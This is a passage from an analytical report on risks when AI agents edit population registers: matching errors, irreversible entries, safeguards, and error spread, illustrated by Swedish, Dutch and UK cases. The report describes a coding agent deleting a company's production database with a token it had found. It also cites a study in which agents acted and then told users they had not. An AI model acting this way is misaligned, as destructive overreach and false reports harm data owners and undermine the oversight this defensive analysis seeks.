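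Even then, the stored collection will cover only people who have come in for an identity check. Most people already in the register will be missing from it at first, so a search that finds no match is weak evidence that the newcomer isn't already registered.

A search can also return the wrong person. Suppose a face comparison confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons. Checking a man against his own passport takes one comparison, so a stranger with a borrowed passport would almost never pass. Searching for the man among 10.6 million stored faces takes 10.6 million comparisons and would return about 11 strangers. Even at one error in a billion, 100,000 such searches would return about 1,060 strangers. If few newcomers have a second identity, most hits would be false, for the same reason that most flags were false in the search for wrong entries. These error rates are invented, and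 combining faces with fingerprints would lower them, but the number of false hits would still grow with the size of the collection.

A correct hit shows that one person has two identities, but not which name is genuine or whether the person lied or an office made a mistake.

Some people also can't give a usable fingerprint. In Rajasthan, the family of Parbho Devi Gujari, who is over 80, said her prints no longer matched those in Aadhaar. Kanku Devi Bhil's hand shakes too much for the scanner. The state offered a one-time code by phone instead, but she has no phone. A village official told the Pulitzer Center's reporter he estimated that nearly 10 percent of eligible people had difficulty verifying themselves online, for this and other reasons. A failed scan should lead to another way of proving identity, and it is not evidence of whether someone is alive or where they live.

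Storing biometric data for a whole population is also a serious intrusion, and Swedish law limits it. Under Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i folkbokföringsdatalagen (2026:126)* (2026), officials may search by face or fingerprint only to check the identity of someone who appears in person, or for certain comparisons by the police and with the Migration Agency's files. Skatteverket may keep the data for 15 years, or for three if they come from a child under 12. It wants to keep them for life, because otherwise it can't tell whether the same person is still using an identity decades later.

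The government concluded that people should have no right to object to the storage, since those with something to hide could then opt out. The Left Party wanted officials to have some indication of a false identity before comparing the two agencies' files, and pointed out that the government couldn't say how common false identities were. The Green Party warned that the checks would in practice affect people with foreign backgrounds most. That seems likely, since people who move to Sweden have to show who they are far more often than people born there.

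### When an agent should decline to match

Fellegi and Sunter's method has three outcomes: accept the match, reject it, or leave it for a person to examine. An agent also needs the third option, and how often it should use that option depends on what will be done with the result.

One way to set the limit is to compare the harm of a false match with the cost of a manual review. If a false match does as much harm as 100 reviews cost, an agent should accept a match only when it would be wrong less than once in 100 times. The following costs are invented:

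| Action | Harm of a false match, in reviews | Odds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Send a reminder | 5 | 4 to 1 |
| Change an address | 100 | 99 to 1 |
| Record a death | 1,000 | 999 to 1 |

Odds of 6 to 1 would be enough for the reminder. At 237 to 1, an agent could change the address of the person with rare names, but it should not record a death on the same evidence.

Whatever the calculated odds, there are situations in which the agent should stop:

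- Two or more records fit about equally well.
- The identity number points to one person, and the name or date of birth to another.
- The person may not be in the register at all.
- The calculation relies on details that go together, as with twins.

Often the best response is to ask for one more detail. Suppose the place of birth also agrees, with an *m* of 0.95 and a *u* of 0.01. The odds for the person with common names rise from 6 to 1 to about 560 to 1, if the new field is independent of the others. A clerk who sees only what the agent saw can't do much better than the agent, so a review is useful mainly if the clerk can call the hospital or ask the family.

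The agent should also record how certain a match is. Swedish law offers a precedent, since the details registered for people with coordination numbers include whether their identity is proven, probable or uncertain (Svensk författningssamling, 2026). An agent could attach a document to a case as "probably this person", list the other candidates, and leave the register entry unchanged until someone has determined which person the document concerns.

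Declining to match a record must not penalise the person concerned. People with common or variably spelt names will have to wait more often, and an authority that stops their money in the meantime is acting as if a match had been made. At the end of 2024, Rajasthan's pension department promised that it would no longer cancel a pension over mismatched data until local staff had checked the case. But it would still stop the payments, which had been the only regular source of cash for Sangri Devi's family. An existing payment should normally continue until somebody has established whose record is wrong.

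## Writing an entry and undoing it

An agent that has found the right record can still write something false in it. If somebody notices, a clerk can restore the old entry, but that doesn't undo anything other people did in the meantime based on the false one.

### Three kinds of irreversibility

Lost data is the simplest obstacle to undoing an entry. If an agent overwrites an address and nobody has a copy, the old address is gone. The evidence behind an entry can disappear too. *Godkjenning av bevarings- og kassasjonsplan for Folkeregisteret*, a decision by Norway's national archives (Arkivverket), requires the population register to discard its case papers when it only records somebody else's decision, except for birth notices and paternity cases. If an agent miscopied a foreign divorce, a clerk might have to ask the foreign court for the judgment again.

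The legal effects of a wrong entry can remain after it is corrected. The Dutch immigration service, IND, warns its staff that relying on a wrong entry in the population register can lead them to grant a permit or Dutch nationality by mistake. Correcting the entry doesn't cancel the permit, because someone has to decide separately whether to withdraw it. A correction can also cause new problems. A checklist from NVVB (2018), the Dutch association for civil registration staff, requires clerks to warn people who want their identity data changed that bodies that may have granted them benefits based on the old data will be told of the change. The immigration service will also be told, and may review their right to stay.

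An entry can also harm a person's life in ways that are hard to undo. A woman who loses her flat because her benefits stopped may get the money back, but by then someone else lives in the flat.

The three kinds of irreversibility look different for different entries:

| Wrong entry | Restoring the data | Legal effects that may remain | Harm that money may not repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Easy if the old one is on file | A missed deadline for an appeal | A lost school place |
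| Death | Easy | An estate already shared out | Weeks without medicine |
| Parent | Easy to retype, hard to prove | Inheritance, or a nationality that came through the parent | Years apart |
| Removal of nationality or residence | Easy | A gap in the years of residence that a permit requires | Detention or deportation |

The damage therefore depends less on the size of the edit than on how long the entry stood and who acted on it. A wrong address probably does no harm if a clerk corrects it within the hour, but it can make someone lose their case if it stands during an appeal period.

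An entry can be much harder to remove than to write, as cases about parenthood show. NVVB's *DNA-verwantschap ≠ onomstotelijk onjuiste gegevens in BRP!* discusses a 2019 ruling by the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, that a DNA test showing kinship with more than 99.9999 percent probability did not prove that the registered data were wrong. The court has since relaxed its standard. According to a later NVVB summary, the documents must now show beyond reasonable doubt that the new data are right, but they no longer have to prove conclusively that the old data are wrong. That is still a demanding standard for someone whose entry an agent based on one unclear letter.

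The effect of a wrong entry on nationality or residence depends largely on whether the entry is constitutive, meaning that it creates or ends the status rather than just recording it. If the register only records a woman's nationality, she remained a citizen despite the wrong entry, and a court can confirm this. If the entry itself ended her right to live in the country, she may have had no such right until someone restored it, unless the law makes the correction retroactive. A border officer checking the register would probably treat her the same way in both cases.

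### Voiding instead of deleting

Most well-designed registers keep a wrong entry and mark it as void to prevent data loss. Denmark's population register, CPR, has separate functions for reporting a person's earlier names, correcting them and undoing them. The list of former addresses in CPR's handbook (2020) includes a mark for corrected or undone rows and the dates on which they were created and updated.

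Norway's register mostly works this way too. NHN's *Handling discontinued entries in the Person API* (2025) explains the rules for the health service's copy of the register. If a person's record should never have existed, for instance because the identity was false, officials mark the person and the number as discontinued and leave the rest of the record unchanged. When duplicates are merged, however, the register moves everything to one record and deletes the other, and the health service's copy keeps only a nearly empty record for the deleted one.

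This is awkward if the merger was based on a false match. NHN's *Person API information model* (2026) mentions people whom the register has restored by splitting a record, so a merger can be reversed. But these people get a new internal identifier, which has to replace the old one in any system that stored it.

A register needs two kinds of dates to keep a useful history. Valid time is when a fact was true, and recorded time is when the register showed it as true. Rigsarkivet's *Anvisning i aflevering af bitemporale data* (2020), a guide from the Danish national archives, gives the example of a man called Jacobsen who married on 16 July 2018 and took the name Knudsen. The authorities recorded the change on 6 August, so on 1 August the register still listed him as Jacobsen even though his name was already Knudsen.

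*The TSQL2 Data Model* (Jensen, Snodgrass and Soo, 1994) already compared 23 ways of attaching such times to data. In Denmark, Datafordeler's *Modelregler for grunddata* now requires the state's basic data on people, companies, property and addresses to carry both times and to name the actors involved.

### What was true and what the authority believed

Suppose that on 3 March an agent enters that Maria Holm died on 1 March, when the hospital's message was about another woman. The pension office reads the entry and stops her pension on 10 March. She complains, and on 20 March a clerk corrects the register. If nobody deletes anything, her record then contains four rows:

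| Status | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 4 May 1950 | no end | 9 May 1950 | 3 March |
| Alive | 4 May 1950 | 1 March | 3 March | 20 March |
| Dead | 1 March | no end | 3 March | 20 March |
| Alive | 4 May 1950 | no end | 20 March | no end |

Each period includes its first day but not its last. The register must now be able to answer two questions about 10 March.

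To answer the question "What did we believe on 10 March?", a clerk takes the rows that were on record that day, the second and third, and looks for the one that covers 10 March. That row lists Maria Holm as dead.

To answer "What was true on 10 March?", the clerk this time uses only what is on record today, which is the last row, and answers that she was alive. This is what the authority now believes was true, and a later correction could change it again.

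Both answers are needed. The first shows that the pension office acted on what the register showed at the time, so the fault lies elsewhere. It also shows that anyone else who looked her up between 3 and 20 March got the same false information. The second shows that the pension was due all along and that the office has to pay the arrears.

An agent could spoil this history in two ways. If it overwrote "dead" with "alive", the pension office would seem to have stopped the money for no reason. If it treated the correction as a new event and entered that she was alive from 20 March, the register would show her as dead for the 19 days before that, and the pension office could refuse to pay for those days. A language model might well write "Maria Holm is alive as of 20 March", because it is a natural sentence. An agent therefore needs separate functions for recording that something has changed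 and for recording that an earlier entry was wrong.

Even small corrections take several steps. VNG Realisatie's *Representatie materiële en formele historie* (2012), the Dutch municipalities' standard, gives an example in which correcting a move from one street to another means closing two rows and adding two new ones. An agent that stopped halfway could leave someone with two addresses or none. The usual protection is a database transaction, which carries out either all the steps or none.

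Real systems don't always keep this much. In the Norwegian health service's copy, names and addresses come as lists of current and former values, but the field for death contains either one set of data or nothing. After a correction in a case like Maria Holm's, that field would no longer show the mistake, although the separate list of statuses might.

According to RvIG's *Logisch Ontwerp BRP* (2026), the design of the Dutch population register, users can receive an entry with a mark showing that it is under investigation or incorrect. But in another version of the design from RvIG, the register keeps no history of the investigation mark, and a later investigation overwrites the details of an earlier one. A clerk might then find out that an entry was wrong on 10 March, but not that a colleague had already doubted it.

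### Ledgers that nobody can alter

A blockchain goes further and makes deletion nearly impossible. It is a ledger copied across many computers. Each new block of data includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone with a copy can detect a later change. This might appeal to a state that worries about an agent or a corrupt official secretly changing old records.

EU law, however, gives people a right to have wrong data about them corrected and sometimes erased. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, says in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that an organisation can't use the limits of its technology as an excuse for not correcting data. In some cases it can make the correction by adding a later transaction that cancels the earlier one, which stays in the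 chain. Maria Holm's four rows work in much the same way, so a ledger that doesn't allow deletion can be compatible with the right to correction.

The conflict arises when wrong or outdated data must be erased. Suppose an agent puts the secret address of a woman hiding from a violent former husband on a blockchain that many offices can read. A cancelling transaction would leave the address visible to all of them. The EDPB warns that if the chain's designers made no provision for deletion, removing such data may require deleting the whole chain.

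The board therefore recommends keeping personal data in an ordinary database. If a chain is necessary, it should contain only a proof, such as a code calculated from the entry and a secret key. Anyone who has the entry and the key can use the code to check that nobody has changed the entry. The board counts the code as personal data until the authority deletes the entry and the key, after which the code should no longer identify anyone. The guidelines also cover programs on a chain that make decisions automatically. Where the EU's rules on automated decisions apply, people must be able to contest a decision even after the program has carried it out.

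During the public consultation, Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected that the draft overlooked the defining feature of a blockchain and didn't reflect how such systems operate. The final version changed little, according to *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May. The objection has some force for a public chain that nobody controls, but it is weak for a population register, because a state that can't correct its ledger chose to use that ledger. A single authority can get most of the benefit of a blockchain from an ordinary log, provided that the agent whose work it records cannot alter it.

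### An agent that deleted its company's data

A history of changes can't be used to undo an error if an agent can delete the database that contains it. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, and the backups stored with it. The deletion took one call to the cloud provider, Railway, and nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in a post under the name lifeof_jer, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

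The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the agent encountered a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, and the company hadn't realised the token allowed this. As far as anyone has reported, the agent had not been hacked. The Verge advises some caution because part of the story comes from the agent's own explanation, and a language model may be wrong about why it did something. The company eventually recovered the data.

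The weaknesses in the car rental company's system were ordinary ones. The token allowed far more than the task required, the backups could be lost along with the data, and no safeguard outside the agent checked its actions before they took effect. A register office that gave an agent write access could have all three weaknesses without noticing, though one hopes that states guard their backups better.

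### Do agents know when to stop?

A good enough agent might pause before a step like that. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 17 models with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated offices and services. In one version of each task, the agent should do what the user asks. The other version differs in a single detail, such as a missing fact or a broken tool, that should make the agent refuse or ask a question. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets half of the tasks right but none of the pairs.

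On average, the models were right 80.6 percent of the time when they should have acted, but 59.1 percent of the time when they should have held back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5 percent of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than a point lower and was the only model better at holding back than at acting.

Three of the findings bear directly on registers:

- Models were no more careful when a mistake would change data. They held back correctly in 58.5 percent of the tasks that involved changes and in 61.8 percent of those that only called for a report.
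- Conflicting evidence was the hardest problem, with 28 percent of pairs right. In a register office, two documents that disagree are an everyday event.
- Some agents acted first and checked afterwards. Several cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An agent could similarly close someone's old address and then discover that the new one doesn't exist.

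In 115 runs, or 2.6 percent of those in which it should have held back, an agent acted but led the user to believe it had not. An authority should therefore rely on the register's own log, and never on the agent's summary, to learn what an agent did.

The tasks were artificial, and each model tried each one only once. Newer models have since come out, but they won't necessarily do better. Across earlier generations, the Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back by 13 and 22 points respectively, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at holding back.

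Instructions can help an agent decide when to ask a human. In another test, *SteerBench-Work* (2026), the standard prompt instructed models to involve a human only when a step was materially risky, for example because it was destructive, sensitive or hard to reverse. Nearly every change to civil status fits that description. An agent that followed this instruction would ask a human almost every time, so the authority might as well build the question into the system instead of relying on the model to ask it.

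### Safeguards on a write

The simplest safeguard is to let the agent only propose entries. The Netherlands already does something like this without agents. Under the rules described in Internetconsultatie.nl's *Wijziging Regeling BRP t.b.v. LAA onderzoek Rechtmatige Bewoning en proef Leegstand*, the interior minister can use risk profiles to look for addresses that may be wrong. A match produces a signal for an address investigation but doesn't change the entry. Someone reviewing a proposed entry can catch any kind of error, including one caused by a hidden instruction in a document, but not if they approve whatever arrives. Reviewing proposals also takes clerks' time, and in an office with a backlog, a proposal may wait for weeks.

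Ordinary software that the agent can't change can check the proposal against the rules before a person sees it. Denmark's CPR has a separate service for each kind of event, such as a move, a wedding or a death, and its server sets which fields the user's program must, may or can't fill in. An agent with access only to the service for moves could not have recorded Maria Holm's death.

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested such checks on 9,930 commands of the kind programmers type into a computer. A fixed program caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands but also stopped 10 percent of the valid ones. The two simplest checks, on the form of the command and on whether the program it called existed, caught half of the invalid commands without stopping any valid ones. In a register, equivalent checks would refuse a wedding date before the bride's birth or an identity number that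 nobody has.

In the same study, when a file had shifted by one line, edits that gave only a line number damaged 99.1 percent of the files without producing an error. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed without damaging the file. An agent should likewise have to state the old value, as in "change the address from 4 Mill Lane to 9 Church Street". The register can then reject the change if the person no longer lives at 4 Mill Lane, or if the agent has opened somebody else's record.

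Rule checks miss false entries that look normal. Maria Holm was 75, so a program would not flag an entry recording her death on 1 March. Rule checks may also keep rejecting correct entries for people with unusual circumstances, such as someone who has only one name.

The argument for a waiting period with notice is that only Maria Holm could have known at once that the report was wrong. If the register had written to her on 3 March and waited two weeks, she could have objected before the pension office saw anything. But the notice is useless if it goes to an old address or a full mailbox. Silence proves as little here as it did with the Swedish letters about newcomers at an address, and if the person really had died, silence is what one would expect. The wait also delays every correct entry, and a notice can be dangerous, for instance if it alerts a violent husband that his wife is moving.

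A second approver catches slips by the first and makes it harder for one corrupt official to act alone. Suppose that each approver misses 10 percent of wrong entries. If they work independently, only 1 percent will get past both, but if the second mostly trusts the first, the figure stays close to 10 percent for twice the work. A second agent built on the same model is a poor choice for this role because the same misleading letter may fool both. As with uncertain matches, the second approver helps most by checking a different source, such as by calling the hospital.

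None of this prevents a faulty agent from making the same mistake thousands of times, so there should also be a cap on bulk changes. In the Indian district of Yamunanagar, the number of pensions stopped rose fourteenfold, from an average of about 7 a day to 97. A limit of 20 a day would have halted the process on the first day, if the stops were spread evenly. A cap doesn't prevent a single death from being recorded by mistake, or errors that stay below the limit. It also hinders legitimate bulk changes, such as when a municipality merges with its neighbour and thousands of addresses change overnight. The cap must count the records affected, not the commands, because PocketOS lost everything to a single command.

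Finally, the authority needs a tested way to undo an agent's entries. Restoring yesterday's backup would remove the agent's errors, but also every birth and marriage that clerks had entered since. A better method is to label each entry with the agent and the run that produced it, so that staff can void one faulty run and leave the rest alone. This takes storage, planning and regular drills, ideally on a copy of the register, with the backups out of the agent's reach. A register can lack a way to reverse a change for years. The change log of the CPR handbook shows that a function for reactivating an annulled identity number was added only in August 2019. Undoing entries limits the loss of data, but it comes too late for a pensioner who has already gone without her medicine, and it doesn't correct the copies that others have made.

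### The case for writing faster

All these safeguards take time, and people can suffer from a missing entry as much as from a wrong one. A newborn without an identity number, a man who can't remarry because nobody has recorded his divorce, and a family with the wrong school district all want an answer now. The people whom Sweden removed from the register as missing, though they had probably never left, waited about two months on average to be restored. If an agent could read their leases and pay slips and restore them within a day, making them wait for the safeguards would do more harm than letting the agent act.

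Automatic entry can also work well, as it does for Swedish birth notices, because the midwife was at the birth, the form covers only a few facts and a mistake is likely to be noticed soon. An agent could work similarly fast when the evidence arrives as letters and scans, but that evidence is less reliable.

Whether a waiting period is worthwhile depends on how often entries are wrong, how many of the errors the wait would catch and how much harm each would do. The figures here are invented, and one unit is the harm of delaying one correct entry. Suppose 2 percent of address changes are wrong, the wait catches 40 percent of these errors, and each does 50 units of harm. Waiting then prevents 0.02 × 0.4 × 50 = 0.4 units of harm per entry but causes about 1, so it is better to write the entry at once and send the notice afterwards. Now suppose only 0.1 percent of death entries are wrong, but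 the wait catches 80 percent of these errors and each does 5,000 units of harm. Waiting then prevents 4 units per entry and still causes about 1, so it is worthwhile even though the errors are rarer.

Corrections should be treated separately, because the safeguards slow them down too. If Maria Holm's correction had also required a two-week wait, she would have remained officially dead until 3 April. An entry that restores someone's pension or right to live in a country should normally take effect faster than one that takes it away. Fraudsters could exploit this, for example by reporting that a dead father is still alive to keep drawing his pension. The authority can resume payments while it checks his identity. This risks losing a month or two of pension, whereas wrongly withholding payments would leave a living person with nothing.

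An urgent entry could also go in at once with a mark that someone is still checking it, like the Dutch notice that an entry is under investigation. A school could enrol a child using a marked address, and a pension office that saw the mark on the entry recording Maria Holm's death could phone her before stopping her pension. This works only if the mark is sent with the entry and the offices that receive it have decided in advance how to respond to it.

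## How an error spreads through copies and certificates

When a clerk corrected Maria Holm's record on 20 March, the register had wrongly listed her as dead for 17 days. The pension office had acted on the error, and other offices and firms could have received it too. These downstream users act on data copied from the register, and a correction in the register doesn't change their copies unless someone sends it to them or they request the data again.

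### One false death in four places

Data leave a register in several ways. Some authorities subscribe and get a message whenever an entry changes. Others fetch a file at fixed times or look a person up when they need to, and private firms such as banks may receive data if the law allows it. Maria Holm's false death could have spread like this:

| Date | Who receives it | What they do | When the correction arrives |
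|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Pension office, by subscription | A fixed rule stops her pension on 10 March | 20 March, but someone must restart the payments |
| 4 March | Her bank, in a daily file | It freezes her account | 21 March, if the file includes corrections |
| 6 March | Her nephew, as a signed extract | He asks an insurer to pay out | Never, unless the insurer checks again |
| 11 March | Housing office, from the pension office | It stops her housing benefit | When the pension office passes it on |

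The housing office is the hardest to reach, because the register's staff may not know it has a copy. The law requires them to tell recipients about a correction, but they can tell only the recipients they know of.

Even a correction that arrives may have no effect. A programmer who writes a rule for deaths may not think to write one for a death recorded by mistake, and the message "alive" would then sit in a queue while the account stays frozen. The Swedish Tax Agency has warned that automation spreads errors, and an agent could spread them further than a fixed rule. An agent at the bank might freeze the account, cancel the cards and notify the electricity company within minutes, leaving the electricity company with a copy of the error that came from the bank.

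### Asking only once

Many governments follow the "once only" principle, under which people give the state a fact once and authorities reuse it. This saves time and helps people who would otherwise lose a benefit because they made a mistake on yet another form. But it also removes the unintended checks that repeated questions provided.

If five offices each ask for an address on their own form and 1 percent of the answers are wrong, their files will contain five wrong addresses for every 100 people. If they all copy one register with the same error rate, there will still be five wrong addresses, but all five will belong to the same person. With separate forms, someone whose tax letters go astray still gets mail from the other four offices, and anyone who compares the files can see a conflict. A person whose address is wrong in the shared register gets no mail from any of the five, and comparing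 the files doesn't reveal the error because they all contain the same address.

The forms also gave people a chance to notice an error. If a person has a 30 percent chance of spotting a wrong entry each time an office asks about it, they have an 83 percent chance of spotting it at least once over five forms. Without the forms, they may learn of the error only when a payment stops. Showing people their data before an authority uses it is a partial remedy. EU rules for sending official documents between countries normally give the user such a preview. This works only if the person is taking part, and a pensioner wrongly recorded as dead would not be asked to check the record.

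An agent can be misled when copies of the same record agree. Suppose a register entry multiplies the odds that a person has died by 20. A separate hospital report might multiply them by another 20, to 400 times the original odds. A bank's copy of the register entry adds no evidence, so it leaves the odds unchanged. An agent that counts the copy as a second source will greatly overestimate the odds, so it needs to trace each piece of data to its original source.

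### Certificates as signed snapshots

People can also use a certificate to give register data to someone else. When an authority issues a digital certificate, its software calculates a signature from the text and a key that only the authority has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed even one letter of the text.

The signature proves who issued the document and that it is unaltered, but not that the entry was right or that the register still contains it. The nephew's extract passes the check on 6 March and still passes on 6 April. If his aunt orders her own extract on 21 March, the two documents contradict each other even though both are authentic. An insurer that has only the nephew's extract has no obvious reason to doubt it, and an agent working for the insurer might report it as "verified".

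There are three usual ways to limit this problem.

To revoke certificates, the issuer publishes a list of those that nobody should accept any longer. In one common design, each certificate contains its position in a row of ones and zeros, and the issuer revokes it by changing the digit at that position. A row for a million certificates takes up 125 kilobytes, so a recipient can download all of it without the issuer learning which certificate is being checked. But revocation fails if the recipient never looks at the list, or looks once and then files the certificate away. The issuer must also know which certificates contained the wrong entry, so the register needs a log of the entries that went into each extract.

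A short-lived certificate needs no revocation list, because it expires by itself. If people always carry a certificate that lasts 24 hours, a wrong one stays valid for an average of 12 hours after the error is corrected. If it lasts three months, the average is about six weeks. Short validity also means that people have to fetch new certificates constantly, which is difficult for someone without a phone or during a network failure.

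With a live query, the recipient checks the register when making a decision instead of relying on an old copy. This requires a legal right of access and a register that is always available. It also reduces privacy, because the register will keep a record that a person has dealt with, say, a debt adviser. If the recipient saves the answer for later use, it creates another copy.

None of these methods would have helped Maria Holm before 20 March. A live query on 10 March would have returned "dead", and a certificate valid for one day would have repeated the error each morning. These methods only reduce how long an error stays in use after somebody has found it. A live query is still the best of the three for a decision that can stop a person's income, because it picks up a correction made the same morning.

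### Digital identity wallets

A digital identity wallet is a phone app that stores signed data from the state and other issuers and lets the owner show selected parts. The EU's version combines two of the methods above. Under its technical framework, issuers of official data must either make the data valid for no more than 24 hours or let recipients check whether it has been revoked. A recipient that can't check has to judge the risk for itself.

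Showing only selected parts of a certificate protects privacy, since a shop can learn that a customer is over 18 without seeing her date of birth. But if "disputed" were a separate field, the owner could show an entry without that warning, so the issuer would have to tie the two together.

EU law requires states to be able to revoke a person's digital identity wallet when that person dies. If a register wrongly records Maria Holm as dead, she could therefore lose the app she would use to log in and complain.

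The EU's digital identity wallet is running late. Each member state must offer one within 24 months of the first detailed rules, which took effect on 24 December 2024, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page by Estonia's information system authority, RIA. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as saying that no state had a deployed or certified wallet in early 2026. The agency was still consulting on a draft certification scheme in April, according to Interoperable Europe, an EU website.

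By September, three countries had delivered a wallet and the other 24 were going to miss the deadline, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker published by the software firm iGrant.io, also listed three wallets in production on 26 October, but noted that Denmark's released app still lacked full wallet functions. Germany plans to launch on 2 January 2027, and Sweden planned only a first version on a test platform for December 2026. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) cited a Latvian official as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline. The official probably meant certified wallets that work across borders, whereas the counts of three include apps that people can already install. Either way, there is still little experience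 of how well revocation works with millions of users.

### The British child benefit case

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped Child Benefit payments to thousands of entitled families because it relied on another department's data. HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the UK. After the first claim, it may have no contact with a family until the child turns 16, so it depends on parents to report a move abroad. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find parents who had moved without telling it.

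The method was data matching, in which software compares two sets of records, and it involved no AI agent. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, decided to open enquiries, suspend payments and end claims.

The travel data came from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which gets passengers' details from airlines before departure. These data show only that someone intended to travel. Britain doesn't collect border control data on people leaving, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. The Home Office told HMRC that the data could only be a starting point for further enquiries.

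HMRC tested the idea between March and December 2024. It sent details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, which identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then looked for signs of a current British job in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages. This check cleared 527 people before anyone contacted them, and other checks removed 79. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and found 61 percent of them ineligible. It saw this as support for suspending payments at once, although it had also suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families.

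For the rollout in August 2025, HMRC moved the employment check from the start of an enquiry to the end. The experienced staff weren't available in time, and HMRC thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The minister Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament in *Child Benefit* that HMRC moved the check to streamline the process.

Two other changes made matters worse. The Home Office now searched five years of travel instead of one, so the match could flag a parent for an absence that ended before the child was born. HMRC hadn't planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. Parents who had travelled to most European countries also received a 14-page letter, and the form, which HMRC hadn't tested, had 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot. HMRC had earlier assessed the risk of wrongly stopping payments as "remote" and "tolerable", according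 to *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, an article by the Belfast news site The Detail.

HMRC opened 219 enquiries in the first week and 5,240 in the week of 20 October. By the end of October it had opened 23,794 and suspended payments in all of them. Complaints about Child Benefit didn't rise, but calls from the affected parents rose from one in the first week to 3,205 in the week of 27 October. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, yet it opened more than 9,000 of the enquiries in the two weeks from 13 October.

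Some families had never left. One had turned back because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Others had flown out and come home by ferry or train, which the flight data didn't cover.

In Northern Ireland, people often fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin, crossing the open land border. The Home Office data contained only the outward flight. Of the 826 claimants there who received enquiries, 744 (90 percent) were eligible, according to a letter from HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026).

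*HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that an HMRC director said the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. This explanation isn't very convincing. If 90 percent of those people were eligible, that would have been 126 cases, compared with about 64 at the pilot's average rate. Anyone who looked at Northern Ireland separately should have noticed the difference. However, the error rate there may have been lower in the pilot, which used only one year of data.

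HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It checked the open cases against employment records and, as a result, automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It let other parents confirm by phone that they lived in Britain. By April 2026, it had confirmed 38 percent of the 23,794 claimants as ineligible and cleared 59 percent, with 3 percent still undecided. In the pilot, the comparable share of ineligible claimants was 54 percent, counting those whom the employment check removed.

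The fall from 54 to 38 percent may partly reflect the phone calls, which made it easier for anyone to pass. But many of the "confirmed" ineligible claimants seem to be people who didn't answer. According to Marks, HMRC had found about 1,000 claimants ineligible by the end of December and 9,600 by the end of February. Dunton reported in January that HMRC presumed people who hadn't responded had left the country. People who live abroad are less likely to answer, but so are people whose letter went to an old address. By late July the number found ineligible had fallen to 9,300, as HMRC reversed some decisions on review.

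HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. The £60 million estimate doesn't subtract the cost of running the scheme or fixing it. By April 2026, HMRC had paid compensation to only 51 claimants, a total of £3,200. HMRC had forecast savings of £366 million over five years, but Marks now expects the scheme to save less.

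HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026 with a limit of 50 new enquiries a week, which it raised to 100 in April. Parents now have a month to reply before their payments stop, and another month before HMRC decides whether to end the claim. HMRC again checks employment at the start, and the travel data include ferries and trains. The scheme leaves out people who travel from Northern Ireland to Ireland.

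By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650. Nearly half of the closed cases were ineligible. The final share may well be higher, because ineligible cases take longer to close. In the first rollout, their share of closed cases rose from 8 percent in November to 41 percent in February.

### How many families lost payments wrongly

Published counts of the eligible families rose as HMRC worked through its cases. HMRC had confirmed 3,673 by 31 October 2025, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*, and 14,994 a month later, according to a written answer by Tomlinson (2025), in *Child Benefit*. In January, HMRC told Parliament that it had resumed payments to 17,048 claimants, or 71 percent, by the end of December.

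In March 2026 the count dropped to 13,700. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of HMRC's letter to Parliament, explains that HMRC had included cases that it assessed but never opened. HMRC's corrected count for the end of December is 12,800, about 4,200 lower than the one it gave in January. The same correction raised the number of Northern Ireland claimants from 346 to about 800. Counting too many cases can't explain an increase, so there must have been other recording errors.

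The corrected count has since risen as HMRC closed the last cases and reversed some of its decisions. The National Audit Office puts it at 14,156 for April 2026, and Marks puts it at about 14,400 for 27 July. The July figure, the best available, means that about 61 percent of the closed cases concerned families who had been entitled to the money all along.

### Before an agent acts on copied data

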